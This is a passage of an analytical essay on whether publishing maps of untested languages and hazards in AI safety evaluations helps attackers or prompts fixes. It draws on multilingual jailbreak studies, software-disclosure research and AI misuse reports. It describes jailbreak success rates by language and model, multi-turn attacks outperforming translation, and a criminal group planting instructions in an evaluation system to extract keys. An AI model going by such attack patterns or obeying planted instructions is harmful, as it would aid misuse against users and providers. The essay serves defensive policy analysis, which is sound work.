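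The pattern is reversed in some models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. English had the highest rate of unsafe answers overall, and 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. An attacker who followed the usual advice to avoid English would have needed about 8.1 tries on average to get an unsafe answer in Bengali, compared with 4.5 in English.

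When Zhang and colleagues corrected for the Grok models failing to understand the other languages, the rates changed by less than one percentage point, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. On a second set of prompts, they again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, out of 53 tested. Eight of the 22 were GPT configurations. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) had similarly reported that English was the safest language for downloadable models but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

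Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one kind of harm generally refuse others, apparently through a shared mechanism. An untested cell for an unusual hazard may therefore be about as well protected as the tested cells around it. The evidence was strong on their main set of prompts but only borderline on the second set. They also found exceptions for certain prompts in certain languages, especially prompts about theft and weapons, so a good average for a language can hide a few poorly protected cells.

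Their statistical model could even make predictions for a language absent from its data. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, it would rank them correctly about 87.5% of the time. Someone with enough results from tested cells can therefore estimate a lot about the untested ones without a map.

A weak grasp of a language can also make a model useless to an attacker. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, counts off-target and incoherent answers separately from harmful ones, and recommends reporting both rates because either can mislead alone. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found that attacks succeeded about equally often on average, 39.96% of the time in languages with fewer resources and 39.34% in the rest. Norwegian had one of the lowest rates, possibly because the models followed instructions in it poorly. A developer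 shouldn't count poor Norwegian as safety, since the next model may be better at it, but an attacker today gets nothing useful from it.

The type of attack sometimes matters more than the language. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that translating a harmful request into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa or Zulu no longer worked on the commercial models they tested. Conversations over several turns did work, producing harmful answers 41.8% to 70.9% of the time in Swahili and 52.7% to 83.6% in English, depending on the model. English was no safer, even though it is the best-tested language. Poor translation also hindered the attackers.

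The choice of model can matter even more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that attacks translated into nine languages, including Albanian and Bulgarian, succeeded 0.1% to 0.6% of the time against a Qwen model and 7.8% to 25.8% of the time against an Olmo model, both downloadable. An attacker who only wants an answer would do better to switch models than to study the gaps in one model's testing, much as RAND's attackers would switch to an easier target.

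These studies provide indirect evidence about empty cells. Researchers tend to look where they expect trouble, and once they publish a test in Bengali, the cell is no longer empty and developers can train on the test. A direct test would draw empty and filled cells at random from a coverage map and attack both with equal effort, which none of these studies did. Many models are probably somewhat weaker in untested languages, but the pattern is too unreliable to predict the result for a particular product, and there is much less evidence on untested hazards.

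### When trying costs almost nothing

Gaikwad's whole experiment, including translation and automated judging, took about two hours on a consumer laptop. It covered 600 requests, or one every 12 seconds. At that speed, the two tries that the map saved in the worked example would take less than half a minute. Even if each cell took 100 requests to judge, the map would save about 45 minutes of computer time, which the attacker would not need to supervise.

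That experiment used a downloaded model, which nobody was watching. An online provider can notice a run of harmful requests and close the account, so the lower rows of the capture table apply. But closing an account is a weak form of capture if the attacker can open another. Attackers can also do much of their practice elsewhere. The review of low-resource languages describes work in Polish in which researchers used a small model to generate attacks that worked on other models. The more an attacker can prepare in private, the fewer risky tries a map can save them.

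Even when requests are easy to send, the results can be hard to check. A fraudster can see at once whether a requested email is any good, but someone who asks for help with a chemical weapon may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and an automated judge may be no better at it. Checking could require time and materials and could expose the attacker to the police. Providers also have more reason to watch for such requests and report the people who make them. A map would therefore help this attacker more than it would help a fraudster, provided that the untested cells really are weaker.

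Automated probing can test every language and known hazard overnight, but it will rarely find a hazard missing from its list. A map entry that named such a hazard would give attackers an idea that probing would not, which is the clearest kind of attention hazard. The entry would be like RAND's hidden junction in the power grid. A publisher could withhold that entry and publish the rest.

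## Whether attackers have used information of this kind

Al-Zawahiri's message shows that a public warning once influenced an attacker, but no published study seems to have measured whether attackers read coverage maps or are more successful after reading one. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* is the closest in subject, but it examines only whether gaps in testing exist, not who exploits them.

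An AI provider could study whether attackers use a map by counting harmful requests in each of its cells before and after publication, and comparing the change with that in similar cells the map left out. Suppose harmful requests in Hausa rose after a map listed Hausa as untested, while those in Yoruba, which the map didn't mention, stayed level. Some of the people sending the Hausa requests had probably read the map, but they might be testers, who also send harmful requests and are more likely than criminals to read about coverage.

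The closest evidence comes from software security, where researchers have counted attacks before and after flaws became public, and from AI companies' descriptions of some of the people they caught misusing their models. Most of it concerns information that is more useful to an attacker than an empty cell in a map of test coverage.

### Attacks after a software flaw becomes public

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer with no real users, so almost anyone who connects to it is looking for a way in. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used records from 14 honeypots over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one by matching the traffic against known attack patterns. They found attempts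 to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

Some of these flaws were still secret when the honeypots recorded the traffic. Looking back, the researchers found that attackers had often used a flaw before anyone announced it. Secret flaws drew an average of 0.55 attacks per computer per day, published flaws without a patch drew 0.45, and patched flaws drew 0.07.

Those averages compare different flaws, so the team also estimated how attacks changed when a flaw's status changed. One method compared changes in attacks from period to period. The other used a regression, a statistical model that allowed each flaw its own usual rate of attack. The figures below are changes in attacks per computer per day.

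| Change in status | Period-to-period comparison, as printed | The same comparison, recalculated | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret to published | +0.74 | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| Published to patched | −0.48 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Secret to patched | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.28 |

The table includes a recalculated column because the printed one appears to contain an error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the printed result was calculated as if they had risen by 1.96. Recalculating from the averages for each period brings the two methods' results closer together and removes most of the apparent effect of publication.

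The study is weak evidence on how much publication adds to attacks. The +0.27 depends almost entirely on the first period, when secret flaws drew 2.38 attacks a day with a standard error of 2.22, so the true rate could easily have been close to zero. The regression's +0.11 is smaller than the standard error of one of the two estimates behind it. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. When the team added time since publication to the model, attacks did jump as a flaw became public and then taper off, as security engineers expect.

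The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, and 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues think the patch helped attackers write their tools faster. If so, attackers move sooner when the published information is more precise, and a coverage map is less precise than either a patch or a description of a flaw.

A study of ordinary computers found much larger increases. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, summarise research they had presented the year before, using records of files downloaded on 11 million computers with Symantec's security software. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched the download history to see when each file had first appeared. Attackers had exploited 18 of the flaws before anyone disclosed them, for 312 days on average, and had used 15 of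 the 18 against fewer than 1,000 computers in the data. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That factor is the top of the range, and the study had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. More importantly, someone already had a working attack on each of the 18 flaws. Bilge and Dumitras suspect that the increase came mostly from other criminals reusing attack code that already worked. The study therefore shows what can happen when a working jailbreak gets out, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when someone announces that nobody has looked for one.

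A study of software flaws bears on whether to release a map now or later. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham analyzed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. When the finder announced a flaw to everyone at once, rather than first reporting it privately, this made attacks start sooner and reach more firms. The total number of attacks was about the same, because the attacks also ended sooner.

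In the LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics, Ransbotham and Mitra warn against concluding that private reporting is better. Attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so the two researchers take the earlier end of attacks on publicly disclosed flaws as a sign that firms defended themselves faster. An empty cell on a map of test coverage gives firms no fix to install, so publishing the map might make attacks start earlier without making them end earlier.

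Immediate announcement also had a stronger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may take advantage of defenders who are already busy. A publisher who released hundreds of empty cells in one day could create the same conditions, which is a modest argument for releasing a large map in stages.

### How many known flaws attackers use

Attackers do not exploit most published software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

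VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) calculates the 1.4% figure by dividing the 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit between January and June by the number of flaws published in the same six months. About 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year, so 1.4% is not the share of this year's flaws that attackers will eventually use. VulnCheck says it is too early to know that share. The figure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

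The trend in the ratio of exploited to published flaws is more informative than its level. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen because the number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number exploited. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Researchers at the security firm Cisco Talos found a similar pattern. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). This suggests that the number of attacks depends more on attackers' time, skill and interests than on how many flaws they can read about.

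Even ready-made attack code often goes unused. VulnCheck (2026) found public code for attacking more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, yet attackers had exploited only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. This is partly because much of the code didn't work or was fake.

When attackers do want something on a list, they act quickly. In November 2026 more than 100 flaws became public in OpenEMR, free software that medical practices use to keep patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. Attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their listing. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, using six of the new flaws and two older ones. A handful of people had evidently seen the list, or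 something derived from it, and picked the few entries that suited them.

The 1.4% figure may be too high or too low for the cells of a coverage map. Attackers should follow up a smaller share of cells than of listed flaws, because a listed flaw is known to exist and its entry names the product and usually the kind of error. But many listed flaws are in obscure software that nobody wants to attack, whereas a product-level map of a popular chatbot would list gaps in something many people already want to break. Those people could concentrate on the few cells closest to what they want.

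### What people who misuse AI read

AI companies watch for misuse of their products and sometimes publish what they find. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google described how government-backed groups had used its Gemini chatbot. Google called their jailbreak attempts "basic" and noted that they relied on publicly available prompts. According to Fortune (2025), one group tried several such prompts to get Gemini to write code for a cyberattack, but the attempts failed. The groups came from more than 20 countries, and according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, they failed to find new techniques or vulnerabilities.

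These attackers used jailbreak instructions that other people had already written. *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) notes that they also used Gemini to research publicly known software flaws. Neither activity involves looking for areas that testers have missed. Someone who pastes in a stranger's jailbreak and gives up when it fails seems unlikely to plan a campaign around a map of untested areas, although a better-resourced attacker might.

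Attackers have since become more capable. By November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had reported malicious software that used AI to change its own behaviour while it ran. In September 2026 the same team counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The team suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions and read patches and disclosure notices than to discover new flaws. If so, AI has made it easier to exploit what defenders publish. Attackers could use the same tools to read a coverage map, though they could also use them to probe every cell without one.

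Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the closest known parallel to attackers reading a map of testing gaps. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One attacker was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to leak it. While preparing attacks on particular companies, the attacker appeared to collect reports of flaws submitted to HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for such reports. The attacker also claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it broke into and extorted.

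So at least one attacker seems to have thought testers' records were worth collecting, and to have worked as a tester too. That is a reason to take misuse of maps seriously. But those records describe demonstrated weaknesses in named companies' systems, not untested areas. Anthropic also doesn't say how much the records helped.

Other groups in the same report did their own searching:

- A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software. If they did, the agents rewrote the software and tried again until nothing detected it.
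- Chinese-speaking operators ran an automated search for flaws in network equipment, which turned up more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a single month.
- A Russian-speaking criminal group found one attack that worked on an AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty others in four days.

None of these groups needed a published list of gaps to start. Their methods support the claim that capable attackers find weaknesses by trial and error, at least in ordinary software. These methods provide less evidence about chatbots' safeguards, because the groups mostly used AI to attack other people's computers rather than mapping what the AI would refuse.

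The criminal group got into one AI vendor by planting instructions in the vendor's automated evaluation system, which then disclosed passwords and access keys. Anthropic reports that other groups have tried to reach restricted models through evaluators and trusted-access programmes. If a map were shown only to vetted readers, an evaluator who held it could become a target for the same people.

These reports can't establish how common any behaviour is, because Anthropic chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Companies can also describe only the misuse they detect, so they would miss an attacker who got help in an untested area without setting off any alarm. If maps did help attackers, these reports might not reflect it.

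Even when a company catches someone misusing its model, its logs show what the person asked for, not what they had read beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a related problem with evidence that attackers are adopting AI, which is that incident and threat-intelligence reports rarely show whether AI or something else caused a trend. It would be similarly hard to tell whether a published map had caused one. WDBO (2026) reports that Anthropic also found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Knowing where those people got their ideas would be especially valuable, but a chat log would seldom show it.

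Conversations among attackers might reveal more. Anthropic has said it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Those firms would be well placed to notice if people began sharing a coverage map or discussing which languages nobody had tested.

### An unpublished gap at Anthropic

The largest known gap in an AI company's protections against biological weapons was not public while it was open. Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail.

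Anthropic uses *classifiers*, automated filters that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of the vendors' checks would not have stopped even the less capable kind of biological attacker that Anthropic plans for. The company acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

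After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

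Even if no harm came from leaving the gap open to 50,000 people for eleven months, that wouldn't show that publishing a gap is safe, because this one was not public. Anthropic itself hadn't noticed it. In May 2025 Anthropic had said that some users could work without the filters, but it described these as users it had vetted by hand, and nobody reading this would have guessed that contract work was a way around the filters. The episode can show whether people who already had access came across the gap and misused it, but not how many others would have applied for the work if they had known.

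People who want to build a biological weapon are also very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would try to get help building one if the chance arose. A random group of 50,000 would then have a 61% chance of containing nobody who would try, so finding no misuse would be the expected result whether or not the gap was dangerous. But publishing the gap could have changed those odds by attracting such people.

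The review was also mostly automated. Staff read 92 transcripts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to flag which of the rest needed attention. Nobody has published how often it misses a harmful conversation, and a careful attacker would have tried to make one look innocent. An attacker hired as a red-teamer could have asked for dangerous help openly, because doing so was part of the job. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it, and staff would then have had to tell it apart from honest testing.

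The case offers little support for secrecy either. Obscurity may have protected the platforms for eleven months, but the result would look the same if no contractor had wanted to misuse them. Obscurity did fail in a separate incident on the same platforms, when a few contractors found a way in without a published map. Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that they had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. The Next Web doesn't report that the contractors had any interest in biology.

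Anthropic wrote that discovering the gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised its February assessment, which had rated the biological risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The February report had omitted the gap, so its readers had no way to know about it.

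Anthropic disclosed the gap about four months after closing it, partly so that other developers would check whether they had the same one. The disclosure publicly identifies a possible weakness at every company that uses contractors in this way, which could lead those companies to fix it or lead an attacker to apply for a job at one of them. Only the companies have the records that would show whether either has happened. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

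## Whether publication gets gaps closed

Anthropic disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms partly so that other developers would look for the same one. Anyone who publishes a coverage map hopes for a similar response. If developers don't respond, buyers can still use the map to avoid a product, but the weaknesses remain and attackers have a list of where to look.

To close a gap, someone has to write the missing test, and if the model fails it, someone has to fix the model. Different people usually do these jobs, and publicity may speed up one without the other.

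### Who can make each repair

Many people can write a missing test. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that outside testers can cover more ground than a developer's own staff because there are far more of them and they have a wider range of expertise. They can also react quickly when a new problem appears. Gaikwad's test of 600 requests in six languages took about two hours. A careful test takes much longer because someone has to find native speakers, write requests that real users might send, and check the answers.

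A map can help outside testers choose what to do first, but it can't give them more time or access. They have the least time just before a model's release, when a fix could still protect every user. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share a single connection with a usage cap. Some tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that to build a harder cybersecurity test responsibly he would have to buy unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says many of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

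Fixing the model is mostly the developer's job. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own filter, but only the developer can change the model behind an online assistant. Adding a filter may take days, while retraining may take months.

The developer of a downloadable model can't recall the copies on other people's computers, so publishing a gap in the model's testing can't repair those copies. Publication can still warn the companies that use the model and lead the developer to release a better version.

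### Publicity and the speed of patching

Software researchers have measured whether publicity makes companies fix flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that public disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. (Two of the four researchers also worked on the honeypot study.) For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, the patch would take 100 days on average. If disclosure raised the chance to 2.5% a day, the average would fall to 40 days.

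However, Shape of Code (2016), a blog that analyses software-engineering data, questioned the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors, based on a plot of how long flaws in the team's data from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched. A plot like this compares public and private disclosures directly, which can mislead because people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors rush to fix them, private disclosure will seem to speed up patching more than it does. A statistical model can adjust for severity, which makes the 2.5-fold estimate more credible than the raw comparison, but it can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

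Publishing a working attack has a worse record. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone released attack code before a patch existed, companies showed no greater urgency about fixing the flaw, and criminals got a head start. The study covers only exploited flaws, so it can't show how often early release does no harm.

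The two studies are compatible, because news of a flaw can put pressure on a vendor without giving attackers a finished tool. An empty cell on a coverage map helps attackers even less, but it probably puts less pressure on the developer too. It doesn't identify anything to fix, and the developer may reasonably reply that nobody has shown anything to be wrong.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is trying out something close to a coverage map. The team normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix before the deadline, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019).

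Since July 2025, the team has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product the flaw affects, when the team reported it and when the 90 days run out. The public learns roughly where the problem is but nothing about how to exploit it.

Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, gave delays between companies as the main reason for it. The maker of a phone chip might fix a flaw in its software, for example, but phone owners remain exposed until the phone's manufacturer adds the fix to an update. Project Zero calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". An early announcement lets the manufacturer know that a fix may be coming, so it can ask the chip maker about it. The announcements also help outsiders track how long a fix takes to reach users. Willis said the trial would not help attackers, because the team withholds anything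 it believes would materially help someone find the flaw.

That answer is a little too confident. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's list had 44 open reports still within the deadline, and 25 of them named Apple's image codecs, the programs that read and write picture files. Someone looking for flaws could sensibly conclude that these codecs are a good place to search. This is also a stronger hint than an empty cell on a coverage map, because the team has already found something there.

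In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the pressure the trial put on vendors but thought that announcements with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He added that Google benefits when its reports reduce confidence in competitors' products. Both worries apply to coverage maps, since an empty cell doesn't show how serious the gap is and some mapmakers sell testing.

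Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives the team's results for flaws it reported in 2026, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* covers those it reported from June to December 2025. The table below counts the entries on the first page as of November 2026 and on the second as of March 2026.

| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 37 | 57 |
| Median time to fix | 75 days | 42 days |
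| Fixed after more than 90 days | 13 | 3 |
| Unfixed, past the deadline | 1 | 6 |
| Unfixed, within the deadline | 0 | 44 |

Fixes appear to have become much faster, but the trial may not be the cause. The 44 open reports will include some slow fixes that are not yet in the 2026 median. The products also differ. For instance, the 2026 reports include four flaws in FreeType, a small font program whose maintainers fixed each of them within four days. There is also no comparison group, because Project Zero announces every flaw it reports.

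The trial's main aim was to get fixes to users sooner. For 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026, the team doesn't know when the fix first reached a user's device. The lists don't record attacks either, so they don't show whether Willis was right about attackers.

A company that arranges for flaws to be published doesn't always fix its own quickly. Five of the six overdue reports from 2026 concern Google's own Pixel and Android products, and three flaws in Google's BigWave took about 200 days to fix.

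### A public map of untested code

Open-source software has had a public map of its untested parts for years. OSS-Fuzz, a free service run by Google, tests more than 1,300 projects by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. It publishes each project's *code coverage*, the share of the code that the tests actually run. A companion tool, Fuzz Introspector, produces much more detailed reports. According to OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind it, each report lists every function with its coverage and complexity, shows where the tests get stuck, and suggests new tests that would reach more code. Each report is roughly a cell-level map of a named product. Fuzz Introspector's *OSS-Fuzz guides* explain how to download the data automatically.

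Testers use these reports to decide what to work on. Fuzz Introspector's *Get ideas for new fuzz targets* recommends looking for functions that lead to a lot of complex code. pwn.college's *All Projects*, a list for students of computer security, points out projects with obvious gaps. One is Alembic, a graphics program with a single test that reaches 10% of the code. Google also shows OSS-Fuzz data to developers deciding which open-source software to build on, as deps.dev's *Introducing OSS-Fuzz insights* describes.

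By July 2023, OSS-Fuzz had helped people find and fix over 9,600 vulnerabilities. But that total measures the value of fuzzing as a whole, and nobody seems to have measured how many new tests people wrote because they read a coverage report.

GStreamer shows how long a visible gap can last. The Ubuntu operating system uses it to open video and audio files, and OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that GStreamer had only two fuzzing programs and about 19% coverage, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzing programs and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. Anyone could look up these figures. The researcher uses them to explain how the flaws survived, but doesn't say that they led him to GStreamer.

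He gives two reasons why such gaps persist. People still have to write the missing tests by hand, and many developers stop paying attention once they have enrolled a project because they assume Google is now protecting it. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them at all. Publishing a map evidently doesn't prevent the false confidence that supporters of publication hope it will reduce.

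The map can also omit whole libraries. Poppler, which Ubuntu uses to display PDF files, has a respectable 60% coverage. But the document viewer built on it also relied on DjVuLibre, a library that the Poppler tests left out entirely, so Poppler's coverage report would not have revealed the gap. The same researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre.

No published account seems to describe an attacker using OSS-Fuzz's coverage data to choose a target. That is mildly reassuring after so many years, although an attacker who did so would leave little trace. Hiding the reports would achieve little, because the code and the tests are public and anyone can run them to measure coverage. Outsiders can't measure the coverage of an AI developer's unreported tests.

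Gaps in fuzzing are also easier to fill than gaps in AI safety testing. A volunteer who writes a new fuzzing program gets free computing from Google, and a crash is easy to recognise. Someone who writes self-harm tests in Hausa has to pay for the requests to the model and find people who can judge the answers. If GStreamer's coverage stayed at 19% under the easier conditions, mapmakers shouldn't assume that volunteers will fill the gaps.

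### How AI companies respond to findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied what happens after outside testers find a problem with an AI model (*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies, and 179 of those met the team's criteria for significant risk.

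The team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies probably fixed more than the remaining 25 findings. A developer may quietly retrain a model without crediting the people who found the problem, and this method would count that as no response. So the study gives a minimum for how often companies act. It also shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted, which is a serious problem for mapmakers, who need to know when to change a cell's status.

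*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a company has fixed the problems found in testing. The company would document what it did about each finding and why, and an independent verifier would then repeat the relevant tests. The verifier would also check that the fix works where people use the product and has not broken something else.

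Unlike the findings in the Belfer study, an empty cell on the map comes with no result, so companies would presumably respond to it even less often, unless a regulator or a large customer asked them to.

### More findings than people can handle

Even developers willing to close gaps may fall behind. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, and publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

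| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the backlog tripled because reports arrived much faster than fixes. The comparison is slightly rough because the November totals leave out duplicates that earlier totals included, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Many of the reports were also recent, and maintainers may still fix the flaws they describe.

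Critics have used a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) finds that the 217 are part of the 629 known patches, only some of which the ledger marks "fixed". It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

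The claim that fixes have stalled looks wrong. VulnCheck's own September report, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), put Anthropic's total of patched flaws at 421. That total rose by 208 in the same two months that the ledger added 15. But even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

People also have to check whether a suspected flaw is real before anyone fixes it. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It has sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them, which leaves the checking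 to people with even less time. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had published 34 such reports by early November. They had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor, and were still assessing the other nine.

Testers who follow a coverage map could overload developers in the same way. If a map sends fifty teams to the same empty cell, the developer may receive fifty reports of one failure, some of them mistaken. Anthropic's ledger already contains more than 1,600 duplicates of its own findings. A mapmaker could reduce this waste by marking cells that someone has begun to test.

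Big companies cope better than volunteers. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Leading AI developers resemble Oracle more than curl in having money and staff. But each has to deal with failures in every language and hazard at once, and retraining a model to fix one failure can affect its answers elsewhere.

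AI can also speed up repairs, though less reliably than it speeds up discovery. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. Both had a low rate of complete fixes. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. AI developers can make the same mistake if they train a model to refuse the exact requests in a published test, because the map then shows the gap as closed while users are little safer.

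### When attackers get there first

Publication does more harm than good when attackers use the information before defenders can act on it and would otherwise have taken much longer to find the weakness. Security researchers think of this as a race, in which the result depends on how fast each side acts.

Suppose an untested cell contains a weakness. If nobody publishes the map, attackers would find it after 12 months and the developer would fix it after 18, so attackers could use it for six months. If someone publishes the map, attackers would find the weakness after two months.

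| When the developer fixes it after publication | How long attackers can use it |
|---|---|
| Month 1 | Not at all |
| Month 5 | 3 months |
| Month 8 | 6 months, as with a secret map |
| Month 14 | 12 months |
| Month 18, as if nobody had published | 16 months |

In this case, publication makes attacks start ten months earlier, so it does good only if it makes the fix arrive more than ten months earlier. If attackers already know about the weakness, publication can't make them start earlier, and even a slightly earlier fix is a gain. Attackers never lose access to a model they have downloaded, so only better-informed users and a safer next version can offset the harm of an earlier start.

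When the person at risk is the user, as in most of the self-harm row, the harm starts the day the product launches, whether or not anyone publishes, so any earlier fix helps.

The example assumes that the cell is weak. If it isn't, the only downside of publication is the effort of testing the cell, and everyone learns that the model performs well there. A publisher doesn't know in advance which cells are weak, but can find out how quickly someone could test the cells and whether the developer has people ready to deal with the results.

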